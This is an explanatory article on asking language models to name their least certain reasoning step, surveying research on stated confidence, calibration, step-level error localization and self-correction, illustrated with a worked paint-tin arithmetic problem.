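# Asking a language model which reasoning step it is least sure of, and what the answer reveals

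## What is being asked when a model is asked for its least certain step?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out their reasoning along with an answer. A reader who cannot check all of it can then ask the model which step it is least sure of. This weakest-step question is one of a few prompts meant to get a model to identify weak points in its own argument. In a related technique, the reasoning-only prompt, the reader requests the argument without its conclusion and judges what follows from it. Both prompts take one line of typing and work with any chat model. Experiments can test whether the step a model names is the wrong one, but the question has at least four readings, and an experiment can test only one of them at a time.

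Take a small problem. A hall has 120 m² of wall, and doors and windows take up 14 m² of that. The rest needs two coats of paint. A litre covers 11 m², and paint comes in 4-litre tins. How many tins should the caretaker buy? Suppose a model answers like this:

1. A litre goes as far on the second coat as on the first, so it covers 11 m² each time.
2. Without the doors and windows, the wall area is 120 − 14 = 116 m².
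3. Two coats double the area to cover: 2 × 116 = 232 m².
4. 232 ÷ 11 = 21.1, so the job takes 21.1 litres.
5. 21.1 ÷ 4 = 5.3, so the caretaker should buy 6 tins.

Step 2 is wrong. The area is 106 m², which requires 19.3 litres, or 5 tins. If the caretaker asks for the least certain step, the model might well name step 1 and add that a second coat often goes further than the first. This is sensible but doesn't help, because even at 12 m² per litre on the second coat, the model's figures still come to 6 tins.

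### The terms

The numbered list is a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before or with its answer. Writing it tends to improve the answer. OpenAI's *Techniques to improve reliability* gives the example of a juggler with 16 balls, half of them golf balls, and half of the golf balls blue. An older model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, wrongly counted 8 blue golf balls when it answered immediately. It solved the problem reliably once the prompt included "Let's think step by step".

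A step is one numbered unit of this reasoning, and somebody has to decide how big a unit is. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, told models to put "a single observation, calculation, or deduction" in each step. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, counted every sentence as a step. The size matters because if the paint answer had been one long paragraph, naming that paragraph would have told the caretaker nothing.

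Stated confidence is how sure a model says it is, in words or as a number. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to attach phrases such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence" to its answers. Stated confidence differs from the probability a model assigns to each next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. Every word can fit the words before it in a false sentence, such as "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023). A word can also have a low probability without being wrong. Wen and colleagues found that Llama gave "At" a probability of only 0.25 at the start of a sentence, because "After" and "Now" would have worked just as well. Token probabilities and a model's activations are internal signals, which may carry information about likely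 error whether or not the model states it.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model rates a hundred steps at 80% and 80 of them are right, its ratings are well calibrated at that level. AUROC instead measures the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step has a lower rating than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong steps have ratings of 60% and 90%, and three right steps have ratings of 80%, 95% and 99%. The wrong step has the lower rating in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong step and a right one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

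Identifying the weakest step requires a model to rank its steps well, but its confidence scores need not be calibrated. A model that rated every step at 90% and was right nine times in ten would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not single out any step. If it instead gave 99% to every right step and 98% to every wrong one, its scores would be badly calibrated but would always rank the wrong steps lowest. Published AUROC figures can be misleading here because they can pool steps from many problems, while the user needs a ranking within one answer. A model that gives low confidence to every step of a hard problem can do well on the pooled figure and still fail to identify the error in an answer.

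### Four steps that could each be the weakest

The paint answer has a different "weakest" step under each reading of the question. The figures below are invented, and they make the model worse at division than a current model would be. The third column gives results for 100 hypothetical new attempts at each step, starting from the steps before it.

| Step | Stated confidence | Wrong in 100 fresh attempts | Wrong this time? | Tins if the step goes differently |
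|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same coverage on both coats | 80% | 2 | No | 6 |
| 2. Subtract doors and windows | 98% | 1 | Yes | 5 |
| 3. Double for two coats | 99% | 0 | No | 3 |
| 4. Divide by coverage | 95% | 12 | No | 6 |
| 5. Divide by tin size, round up | 97% | 4 | No | 5 |

The model is least sure of step 1. Step 4 is the most likely to be wrong, because the model gets this division wrong 12 times in 100, although it got it right this time. The first step that is actually wrong is step 2, where the model made an error it rarely makes. The conclusion depends most on step 3, which nobody doubts, because without the second coat the answer would be 3 tins instead of 6.

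Researchers can measure each of these, though the first only partly. They can't directly observe how unsure a model is of a step, so Wen and colleagues used two observable stand-ins: the first wrong step, and the "fragile correct step", which is a correct step that the model tends to get wrong when it writes it again. To find fragile steps, they regenerated a sentence ten times from the same preceding text and had GPT-5.6 judge how often an error appeared. Step 4 of the paint answer is fragile.

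A model that names step 4 has given a defensible reply, though the caretaker still buys one tin too many. A test that scores the reply against the first wrong step will mark it as a miss.

Experiments usually target the first wrong step, partly because it becomes less clear whether later steps are correct. Step 3 doubles 116 correctly, but 232 m² is not the area to cover, so it is unclear whether the step counts as right. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a 2026 paper on models trained to score reasoning steps, cites this ambiguity as its reason for recording only where the first error falls and treating everything after it as unlabelled. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) also had their human labellers stop at the first mistake, in part to keep the cost down.

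Studies define mistakes differently. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had physicists and language models mark the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the earlier reasoning. Their rule excludes plausible but unsupported claims and abandoned approaches. They chose the first false step rather than the step most responsible for the answer because judging responsibility would add a second, less reliable judgment. Experts still often disagree on the exact step.

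*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter test. Its prompt tells the model to stop at the first step it cannot justify from the problem and the earlier steps. The two rules can select different steps in the paint answer. The problem does not specify that coverage is the same on both coats, so a strict reader could stop at step 1, while Yeadon and colleagues' rule places the error in step 2.

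Measuring how much the final answer depends on a step takes a separate experiment. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model (DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B) to ten hard mathematics questions. For a given sentence, they had the model finish the solution 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times after writing a new sentence instead. From the second set, they kept only the cases where the new sentence meant something different. They measured the sentence's importance by how much the two distributions of final answers differed, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Sentences that set a plan or turn back from an earlier idea scored higher than sentences that calculate or recall facts.

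But the result depends on the method. When Bogdan and colleagues instead cut the model off after each sentence and forced an answer, calculations shifted the answer most. Their explanation is that the answer may need a calculation whose result the earlier plan has already settled. This suggests asking about the plan separately, because "which step are you least sure of?" is a different question from "which step would change the answer most if it were different?", and a careful user may want to ask both.

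### What one weak step can do to a chain

Give each step a probability of being right on the assumption that all earlier steps are right, and call these p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. The probability that the whole chain is right is then their product:

P(all steps right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The step probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, because each one is conditional on the earlier steps being correct. No factor is larger than 1, so the product cannot exceed the smallest factor. If one step has a 0.70 probability of being correct, the whole chain has at most a 0.70 probability of being sound.

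Checking the least certain step helps a user more when most of the risk is in that step, as in a chain where nine steps each have a 0.99 chance of being correct and one has a 0.70 chance, than when the risk is spread evenly, as in a chain of ten steps at 0.95 each.

| | Lopsided chain | Even chain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that every step is right | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| The same, after the user confirms the weakest step | 0.91 | 0.63 |
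| If there is an error, chance that the named step is the first one | 76–83% | 8–12% |

(The ranges in the last row reflect the named step's position in the chain.) The two chains are about equally risky before any check. A single check removes most of the risk in the lopsided chain but almost none in the even one, where the model has to pick among ten equally risky steps. In both cases, the user sees only one step number. Asking how much less sure the model is of that step than of the next weakest would help tell the two apart, but only if the ratings are informative. That is a serious condition, because Theron (2026) found in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* that the tested models' step ratings barely changed at errors.

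*Checking reasoning steps*, an exercise in a programming primer by the research organisation Ought, multiplies the probabilities that a model assigns to each step of a solution. In its example, Beth bakes 4 × 2 dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each gets 6. The solution has four steps, all correct. For each one, the program asks a model whether the step is correct, assuming that the previous steps are correct, and records the probability of the reply "Yes". The results are 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, which multiply to 0.18, so a correct solution to a primary-school problem is rated as probably wrong. The lowest probability is for the step that correctly divides 96 by 16. Multiplying the probabilities is reasonable, but the model's probabilities are too low, and the error compounds with each step.

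Multiplying the ratings is less safe when they are not conditional on the earlier steps. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that errors within an answer tend to occur together, so treating steps as independent often fails. In work on the logic of uncertain premises, Adams and Levine (1975) stated a limit that does not assume independence. The probability that a validly drawn conclusion is false cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that each of its premises is false.

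We can apply this to the two chains by now treating their figures as plain probabilities. The lopsided chain has a total uncertainty of 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.39, so the probability that all its steps are right lies between 0.61 and 0.70. For the even chain, that probability lies anywhere between 0.50 and 0.95. Whether errors tend to occur together hardly matters when one step carries most of the risk, but it is most of what matters when the risk is spread out, and separate ratings of each step don't include that information.

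Wu and colleagues also show why the choice between product and minimum matters in training. If every step of a wrong ten-step answer is rated at 80%, the product is 11%, which is reasonable for the whole answer even though each step's rating is too high. If the overall score is the minimum instead, at least one step has to be rated at 11% to get the same result. Training on the minimum therefore rewards a model for concentrating its doubt in one step, which is what the weakest-step question requires.

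Some step scores should not go into either formula. One kind estimates the chance of reaching the correct final answer from the current point. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) advises using the last of these scores rather than their product or minimum, because each one is already an estimate of the final outcome. Another kind is cumulative. Theron had models report, after each step, both their confidence in that step and an "on-track" figure for everything so far. A consistent on-track figure can only fall as a chain grows, so its lowest value always comes at the last step. A sudden drop in the figure could mark an error instead.

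A flawed chain can still lead to the right answer. Of the 2,017 solutions with an error that Theron examined, 231 still reached the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 such cases among 107 flawed solutions to hard physics questions, out of 237 solutions in all. If the paint had come in 6-litre tins, the caretaker's slip would have made no difference, because 21.1 litres and 19.3 litres both take 4 tins. The product therefore tends to understate the chance that the answer is right. A user who only wants the number of tins may not care about the slip, but one who plans to reuse the reasoning for a bigger hall should.

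### The family of prompts

People want these prompts because answers have become long. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences. Wen and colleagues describe a practitioner who suspects that a long response is unreliable and wants a few steps to inspect, since inspecting all of them takes too much work. Their method for finding those steps needs access to the model's internals, which closed commercial models do not give, but a user can type a question without that access.

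The prompts grew out of work on stated confidence that began in earnest in 2022, with Lin, Hilton and Evans and a group at Anthropic. The Anthropic researchers had models propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true, and reported encouraging results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). This is self-verification, in which a model judges its own finished answer. It gives one probability for the whole answer and doesn't identify which step is doubtful. A year later, Xiong and colleagues asked about individual steps. One of their prompts has the model break the problem into steps and give its confidence in each, and they then multiply the ratings.

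Rating each step while writing is still the most studied form. In Theron's version, every step ends with the two percentages described above. The model rates each step before writing the next, so a contradiction three steps later cannot lower the rating. In the weakest-step question itself, the model names its weakest step afterwards, with the complete answer available to it. Few experiments use that exact wording. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses a similar system prompt, which has the model answer first and then point out where its thinking could be wrong or its steps ambiguous. The prompt forbids generic statements and suggestions for repair, and has the model finish with a confidence between 0 and 1. It lets the model list several doubts, whereas the weakest-step question requires it to pick one step.

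A third form tells the model that its answer is wrong and asks it to find the error. The prompt in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* asks for exactly one step number and adds, "Find the originating step, not just the symptom", since a misreading may not cause a visible error until several steps later. This form tests whether a model can locate an error (localization) separately from whether it notices one (detection). Samanta and colleagues separate the two because failures of detection had hidden how well models could localize errors. But being told that the answer is wrong helps the model, and the caretaker with the paint does not have that information to give. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence about the weakest-step question, where the model must first suspect a problem on its own.

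The question "Could you be wrong?" is looser than asking for the least certain step, because the reply need not name a step at all. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, took the question from research on human judgment, where asking people to consider why they might be mistaken can improve their decisions. After ChatGPT-4o answered a question about choice overload (the claim that too many options put people off choosing), this prompt led it to mention a controversy over replication that its first answer had left out. The reply can include evidence from outside the original argument, which a ranking of existing steps cannot. Hills ran each of three cases more than ten times with consistent results, but all three began with a biased, unfounded or incomplete answer, so they cannot show how a model responds to the question when its first answer is sound.

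With the reasoning-only prompt, the caretaker would request steps 1 to 4 without the number of tins, work out the last step alone, and see whether the argument supports a purchase. The model isn't asked to assess itself, so the reader has to do the work of judging the argument. A reader who redoes the subtraction in step 2 will catch the slip, but one who only checks that each line leads to the next will be more confident than before when they arrive at 6 tins.

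## Do the confidence ratings a model gives its steps mark the weak ones?

If a model rated its confidence in each step as it wrote, a reader could check the lowest-rated step without having to ask which was weakest. Theron tested this with four open models on mathematics problems, and the ratings were nearly useless for finding errors. The models' average confidence was still 95% to 100% at the step where their reasoning first went wrong.

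### Ratings written alongside the steps

The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4, which have 7 to 15 billion parameters. Each worked on 400 to 550 problems, from primary-school word problems to mid-level competition mathematics. They made eight attempts at every problem, for a total of 15,200. After each step, the model gave a rating for that step and an on-track rating for all the work so far.

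For each model, Theron then kept only the problems that the model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts. The model can do the reasoning these problems require, so it might have detected its errors on them. This left 2,017 attempts in which the first error had been located. Only 66 of them came from Phi-4, because it solved most of the problems in more than 85% of its attempts.

A much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the errors. It was given the problem, a reference solution and the steps with their ratings removed, and it named the earliest wrong step. A step that reasoned correctly from an earlier wrong figure did not count as an error. To test this judge, Theron ran it on 200 solutions from ProcessBench, a collection in which people have marked the first error. It named the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions, was within one step in 94, and found no error in 97 of 100 correct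 ones. Theron also did a blind check by hand of 30 solutions from the experiment and agreed with the judge on 28. The judge's one-step misses probably did not hide a dip in confidence, because the ratings were just as flat on the steps before and after the located error.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean step rating at the first wrong step | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
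| Mean on-track rating at the first wrong step | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Mean on-track rating in solutions without an error | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Errors where the on-track rating fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Comparable sound steps with such a fall | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| AUROC of the on-track rating, all steps pooled | 0.508 | 0.600 | 0.526 | 0.502 |
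| AUROC of the step number alone | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.706 |
| AUROC of the on-track rating within step position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

Llama comes closest to giving a usable signal. Its on-track rating fell sharply about twice as often at an error as at a sound step of the same depth. In a six-step solution with one error and no other clue to where it is, each step has a 17% chance of being wrong, and a sharp fall at one of them would raise that step's chance to roughly 30%. That is some help, but more than nine in ten of Llama's errors came without such a fall.

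Position needs a control because, as the step-number row shows, a rule that ignores content and calls later steps more doubtful reaches an AUROC of about 0.7. The pooled scoring counts every step from the first error onward as off track, since the chain is no longer sound, so off-track steps are more common toward the end. A rating that drifted downward as the answer got longer would therefore look like error detection. Theron removed this effect by comparing only steps at the same position, such as third steps with third steps, and then averaging across positions. The resulting AUROCs are between 0.500 and 0.561. The step-number rule's success is no reason to check the last step first, since a late step is often off track only because of an earlier error.

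The labels also make the step rating look slightly worse than it is, because the pooled scoring counts a step like the doubling in the paint problem as off track, even though a high rating for it isn't a mistake. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) avoids this problem in one test by leaving out every wrong step after the first. The models answered questions that require several facts in a row, and one of the scores was P(true), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a statement is true. Its AUROC for first wrong steps was between 0.509 and 0.515 in all three models tested. So the poor result doesn't depend on mathematics, on written percentages or on the labelling of later steps.

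The two ratings were also inconsistent. If each step rating assumes that the earlier steps are right, three ratings of 95% should multiply to an on-track rating of 86%. Qwen's on-track rating stayed at about 95%, and at the first wrong step it averaged 9.2 points above the product of the step ratings. In the other three models the gap was below 2 points, but their step ratings were so close to 100% that the product could hardly fall. Theron concludes that the models were repeating the step rating when asked for the on-track rating. A high on-track rating at the end of a long answer therefore doesn't reflect the combined doubt about its steps.

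It is unclear how far this carries over to the weakest-step question, because Theron had the models rate each step straight after writing it and did not test a separate pass in which the model rereads its work. None of the four was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through problems at length before answering. A model's activations can also respond to an error when its ratings stay flat. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), detectors trained on model activations picked up planted errors that stated confidence did not reflect. The ratings do affect what comes next, since models corrected an error more often after Theron replaced their own ratings with 10%.

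### Who does the scoring

Step-by-step scoring has a better reputation than these results would suggest, partly because of work like *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025). That study compared a single confidence score for a whole response with a separate score for each step, where one bad step score is enough to flag the response. Step scores generally detected failures better. But the study counts several kinds of scorer as "self-evaluating", and most of them are not the model that wrote the answer.

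The model tested was Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters. It solved primary-school maths problems with a calculator and answered series of questions about a passage of text. The table gives the AUROC for four of the scorers.

| Scorer | Maths, whole | Maths, by step | Conversation, whole | Conversation, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
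| Llama 3.2 11B, prompted as a judge | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted as a judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| A scorer trained on labelled answers | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |

On mathematics, the model's ratings were close to guessing, whether it gave one rating or several. At best they could flag 13% of the failures, or 10% by step, and catching any more meant flagging every answer. This agrees with Theron, who found that the lowest on-track rating in a solution barely predicted whether the solution was wrong (AUROC 0.508 to 0.550). The disagreement between the two studies mostly disappears when the scorer is the same.

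The gains in the conversation task have another explanation. Each "step" in that task is a complete answer to a new question, and a conversation has 13.5 of them on average. The model got 81% of the single answers right but only 16% of the conversations right from start to finish. One score for a whole conversation has to cover all of its answers, so scoring each answer separately was bound to help. The steps of a single argument are different because they depend on one another, and a reader often can't check one without the rest.

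On mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini did much worse when it scored each step than when it scored the whole response, falling from 0.880 to 0.670. When scoring a step, it saw only the solution up to that point, whereas for the whole response it could also use the later steps and the final result. An impossible answer, such as a negative number of apples, can expose an earlier mistake that looked fine when the model made it. Each extra score is also another chance of a false alarm, which may have contributed to the drop. Mavi and colleagues don't separate these explanations. If the missing context caused the drop, asking for the weakest step has an advantage over rating each step along the way, because the model can see the complete solution when it answers.

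Step scores were more useful than whole-answer scores for one task, finding right answers reached through faulty reasoning, but only when they came from the trained scorer. The model produced such answers to 60 of 879 maths problems. In one case it made up the ages of two people, but its answer was still right because the question needed only their sum. The trained scorer caught 60% of these cases when it scored each step and 37% when it scored the whole response. The model's own ratings caught none when it rated each step and 5% when it rated the whole response.

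### Asking for a comparison instead of a number

Part of the problem is that models use very little of the confidence scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the confidence ratings fell below 50%, and wrong answers got the same few high values as right ones.

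Rewarding a model for accurate ratings doesn't easily cure this. During such training the model learns only from ratings that it actually writes, and Wang and colleagues show that the pressure toward or away from any one rating depends on how often it comes up:

pressure on rating i = πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

Here πᵢ is the probability that the model writes rating i, uᵢ is the average reward for writing it, and J is the average reward across all the ratings the model writes. Suppose 30% is the best rating for a shaky answer, but the model writes it only once in a thousand responses. The training pressure toward 30% is then at most a thousandth of what the difference in reward would otherwise produce. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its calibration improved but its AUROC did not. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, while its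 mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Fine-tuning the model first on examples with ratings from all parts of the scale worked better. Each example's target rating was halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that attempt, counted as 1 or 0. If the model got a question right 80% of the time, a wrong answer had a target of 40% and a right answer had a target of 90%. Five training methods that started from this fine-tuned model all gave better calibration and better separation of right from wrong answers. Chatbot users can't apply this method because it requires retraining the model.

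Asking a model which of two things it is more confident in requires no training and avoids the rating scale, so the model can't reply "95%". Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, tested this on five large models from 2023 and 2024, using 250 multiple-choice questions from each of 14 datasets. They showed a model two questions with its own answers and asked which one it was more confident it had answered correctly. They compared each question with up to 15 others, chosen at random.

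To turn the replies into scores, they treated the questions as players in a tournament. In the Elo system, familiar from chess, every question starts with 1,000 points. The winner of each match takes points from the loser, and takes more of them if the result is a surprise. The Bradley–Terry method looks at all the matches together and finds the scores s that best explain the results, on the assumption that

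P(question i beats question j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A question with a score of 3 should thus win three matches out of four against a question with a score of 1.

Shrivastava and colleagues judged the scores by selective-classification AUC, which measures how accurate a model is when it can withhold its least confident answers. For example, a model might answer three of four questions correctly and rank its wrong answer third in confidence. Its accuracy is then 100% on its top answer and on its top two, 67% on its top three and 75% on all four, for an average of 0.85. If it ranks the wrong answer last, the average rises to 0.94. The full AUC is calculated the same way over a whole dataset.

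Comparisons beat direct 0-to-1 scores by 3.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 6.1 points for Llama 3.1 405B but only 1.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose direct scores were already good. A stronger baseline pooled 15 sampled answers and their ratings for each question. Comparisons beat it by 1.7 points on average, though not for Claude. So the models had some information about their own reliability that the direct scores did not capture.

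Asking for the weakest step also makes the model compare, which is the best argument for preferring it to rating each step. But Shrivastava and colleagues compared whole questions on unrelated subjects, and one of their follow-up tests suggests why comparing steps may be harder. They hid the answers from GPT-4o and asked only which question was more difficult for it. The AUC dropped from 87.2% to 81.9%, not far below the 84% that direct scores achieved with the answers visible. So a good part of the ranking came from recognizing hard questions, which doesn't require finding a fault in any answer. A model that compared the steps of the paint problem by difficulty would pick the division in step 4 over the incorrect subtraction in step 2.

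In another of their tests, letting GPT-4o reason about which question it was more confident in made the ranking slightly worse (86.8%), because the model sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers. So if a model says it is least sure of step 4 and gives a plausible reason, that reason is weak evidence that it picked the right step.

The scores also rest on up to 15 comparisons per question, while a user asks just once about all the steps together. Comparing every pair among ten steps would take 45 prompts. Shrivastava and colleagues mention comparisons among more than two items as future work, so they leave open whether a single choice from a longer list works as well, even for whole questions.

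Asking a model to compare its steps can reveal a difference that a coarse rating scale hid, but only if the difference exists. Phi-4 rated nearly every step at 100%, and if it had no information about which step was wrong, it could only guess when forced to choose one. Researchers could test this directly with little effort by asking a model the weakest-step question after each of the 2,017 flawed solutions that Theron collected and counting how often it names the first wrong step. Random guessing would be right one time in five on a five-step solution, so even a modest improvement over chance would be noticeable.

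### What stated confidence tracks

Confidence ratings that barely predict errors may still predict whether a model will commit to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". The model had no indication of this later choice when it gave the rating. The ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 in AUROC on average over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. The gap was about as large in reasoning models such as Kimi K2 Think as in the others.

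By itself, such a gap proves little. If a model withheld every answer it rated below some cut-off, the rating would predict its choices perfectly, even if it were a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed from the ratings whatever they shared with calibrated token probabilities, which were the better guide to correctness in the non-reasoning models. The remainder still predicted the model's choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (0.49). This argument is weaker for reasoning models, because the probability of one answer token captures only part of their uncertainty, as Kumaran acknowledges. In four of seven comparisons with those models, the stated rating was a better guide to correctness than the token probability.

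If the same holds for steps, a model asked for its least certain step will tend to name the one it is least willing to commit to. That would probably be an assumption that careful writers usually hedge, such as the equal coverage of both coats of paint, rather than a subtraction. This would explain why the model's reply can sound sensible and still miss the error, but it is an extrapolation, because Kumaran studied only complete answers.

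Training may also make confidence track something other than accuracy. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions like those in training, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. On other subjects they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer over the alternatives. A model that consistently favours a wrong answer would then be confident in it.

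Consistency would also mislead the caretaker in the paint problem. In the invented figures, 99 of 100 fresh attempts got the subtraction in step 2 right, so a consistency-based rating would be very high for that step and lower for the division in step 4. These ratings are a reasonable guide to where the model tends to make mistakes, but they fail on the one occasion when the mistake is somewhere else, which can only be caught by reading what the model wrote.

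### Rating before and after the work

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, built this difference into training. They had models rate their confidence before and after attempting a problem. Before starting, a model can only estimate how often it would succeed, so they trained the first rating on the success rate across many attempts. They trained the second on whether the single attempt succeeded. On a mathematics test, this cut the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best method that used one rating.

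Models without that training can also judge their answers better after seeing their own work. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate their confidence before and after solving each problem, and told them not to solve it again for the second rating. On 500 mathematics questions, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.500 before to 0.791 after. Its advance ratings were no better than chance, so judging the question's difficulty from the outside can't explain the improvement. Something in the finished work helped Claude tell right answers from wrong ones, whether it was an error or just signs that Claude had trouble with the problem.

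But the effect is uneven. On logic puzzles, Claude's AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. GPT-5.4's rose slightly in mathematics, logic and trivia, with the largest rise in trivia, from 0.567 to 0.606. Only Claude's gain in mathematics exceeds the margins of error. Kale also found that confidence stayed high after answers the models had made up.

Instructing a model to look for flaws is closer to the weakest-step question. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. The models often rated their confidence in wrong answers above 85%, and longer reasoning made them more overconfident. In a second pass, a model criticized the reasoning and rated the answer again. In their example, a model first gave 1961 as the year Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra, with 75% confidence, when the correct year is 1969.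 On the second pass, the model criticized the reasoning for relying on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%. Second passes improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made it worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Disguising who wrote the answer may help. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that calibration improved by up to 26% when the prompt presented the model's answer as the user's. A user can do something similar by pasting the reasoning into a new conversation without saying where it came from. But better calibration might only mean that all the ratings fall by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking of the steps unchanged.

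### Ratings from stronger models

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models rate their confidence in whole answers better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Two models scored better than the human tester, and scores generally improved with model size and reasoning effort. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, newer models were not always better than older ones, and several models did worse than a calibrated-random baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

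*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people. The models' confidence varied less than their accuracy. If steps follow the same pattern, the ratings for a hard step and an easy one will be closer together than they should be. The order could still be right, and then it would be more useful to know which step is rated lowest than how large the gap is.

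None of these studies of newer models checks step ratings against located errors. Recent work on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, tends to use a different setup. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), GPT-5.5 and two other models carry out the tasks, and a separate model reads the completed record and gives one confidence figure for the whole. No one appears to have published step-by-step ratings from current frontier models, so the flat ratings that Theron found may or may not persist in them. Phi-4 was the largest of the four models Theron tested and the best at mathematics, and its ratings were the flattest. This is a reason not to assume that more capable models avoid the problem, although the four ranged only from 7 to 15 billion parameters, far short of today's strongest models.

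## Can a model find its own wrong step when it is told the answer is wrong?

A model that rates its steps as it writes them has no particular evidence against any one of them. If it is then told that the final answer is wrong, it only has to find the error. Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models this way, and most of them usually named a step at or before their first error. This measure is generous because it also counts answers that name a correct step before the error.

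### Finding an error and repairing it

Around 2023, several studies reported that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Some of these studies used an answer key to stop the reviews as soon as the model got a question right. Under that rule, a review can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the procedure with and without the key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

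| | First answer | Reviews stopped by an answer key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, primary-school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, primary-school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Without the key, all four models that Huang and colleagues tested were less accurate after two reviews than before, and changing the wording of the review prompt did not help. The worst result was on multiple-choice questions about common sense. They suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it toward another option. More generally, they concluded that models can't judge whether their own reasoning is correct. This left open whether a model can find the mistake once it is told there is one.

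In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) studied finding a mistake separately from repairing it. They had Google's PaLM 2 write 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle in which mistakes are clear-cut. In one solution, the model had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. It compared the first letters correctly and sorted the two words beginning with "p", but in step 4 it left "hypochlorite" out of the combined list. The word reappeared in step 5, and the final answer was right. For four of the five kinds of puzzle, at least three people marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program marked the fifth kind, which involves closing brackets in the right order.

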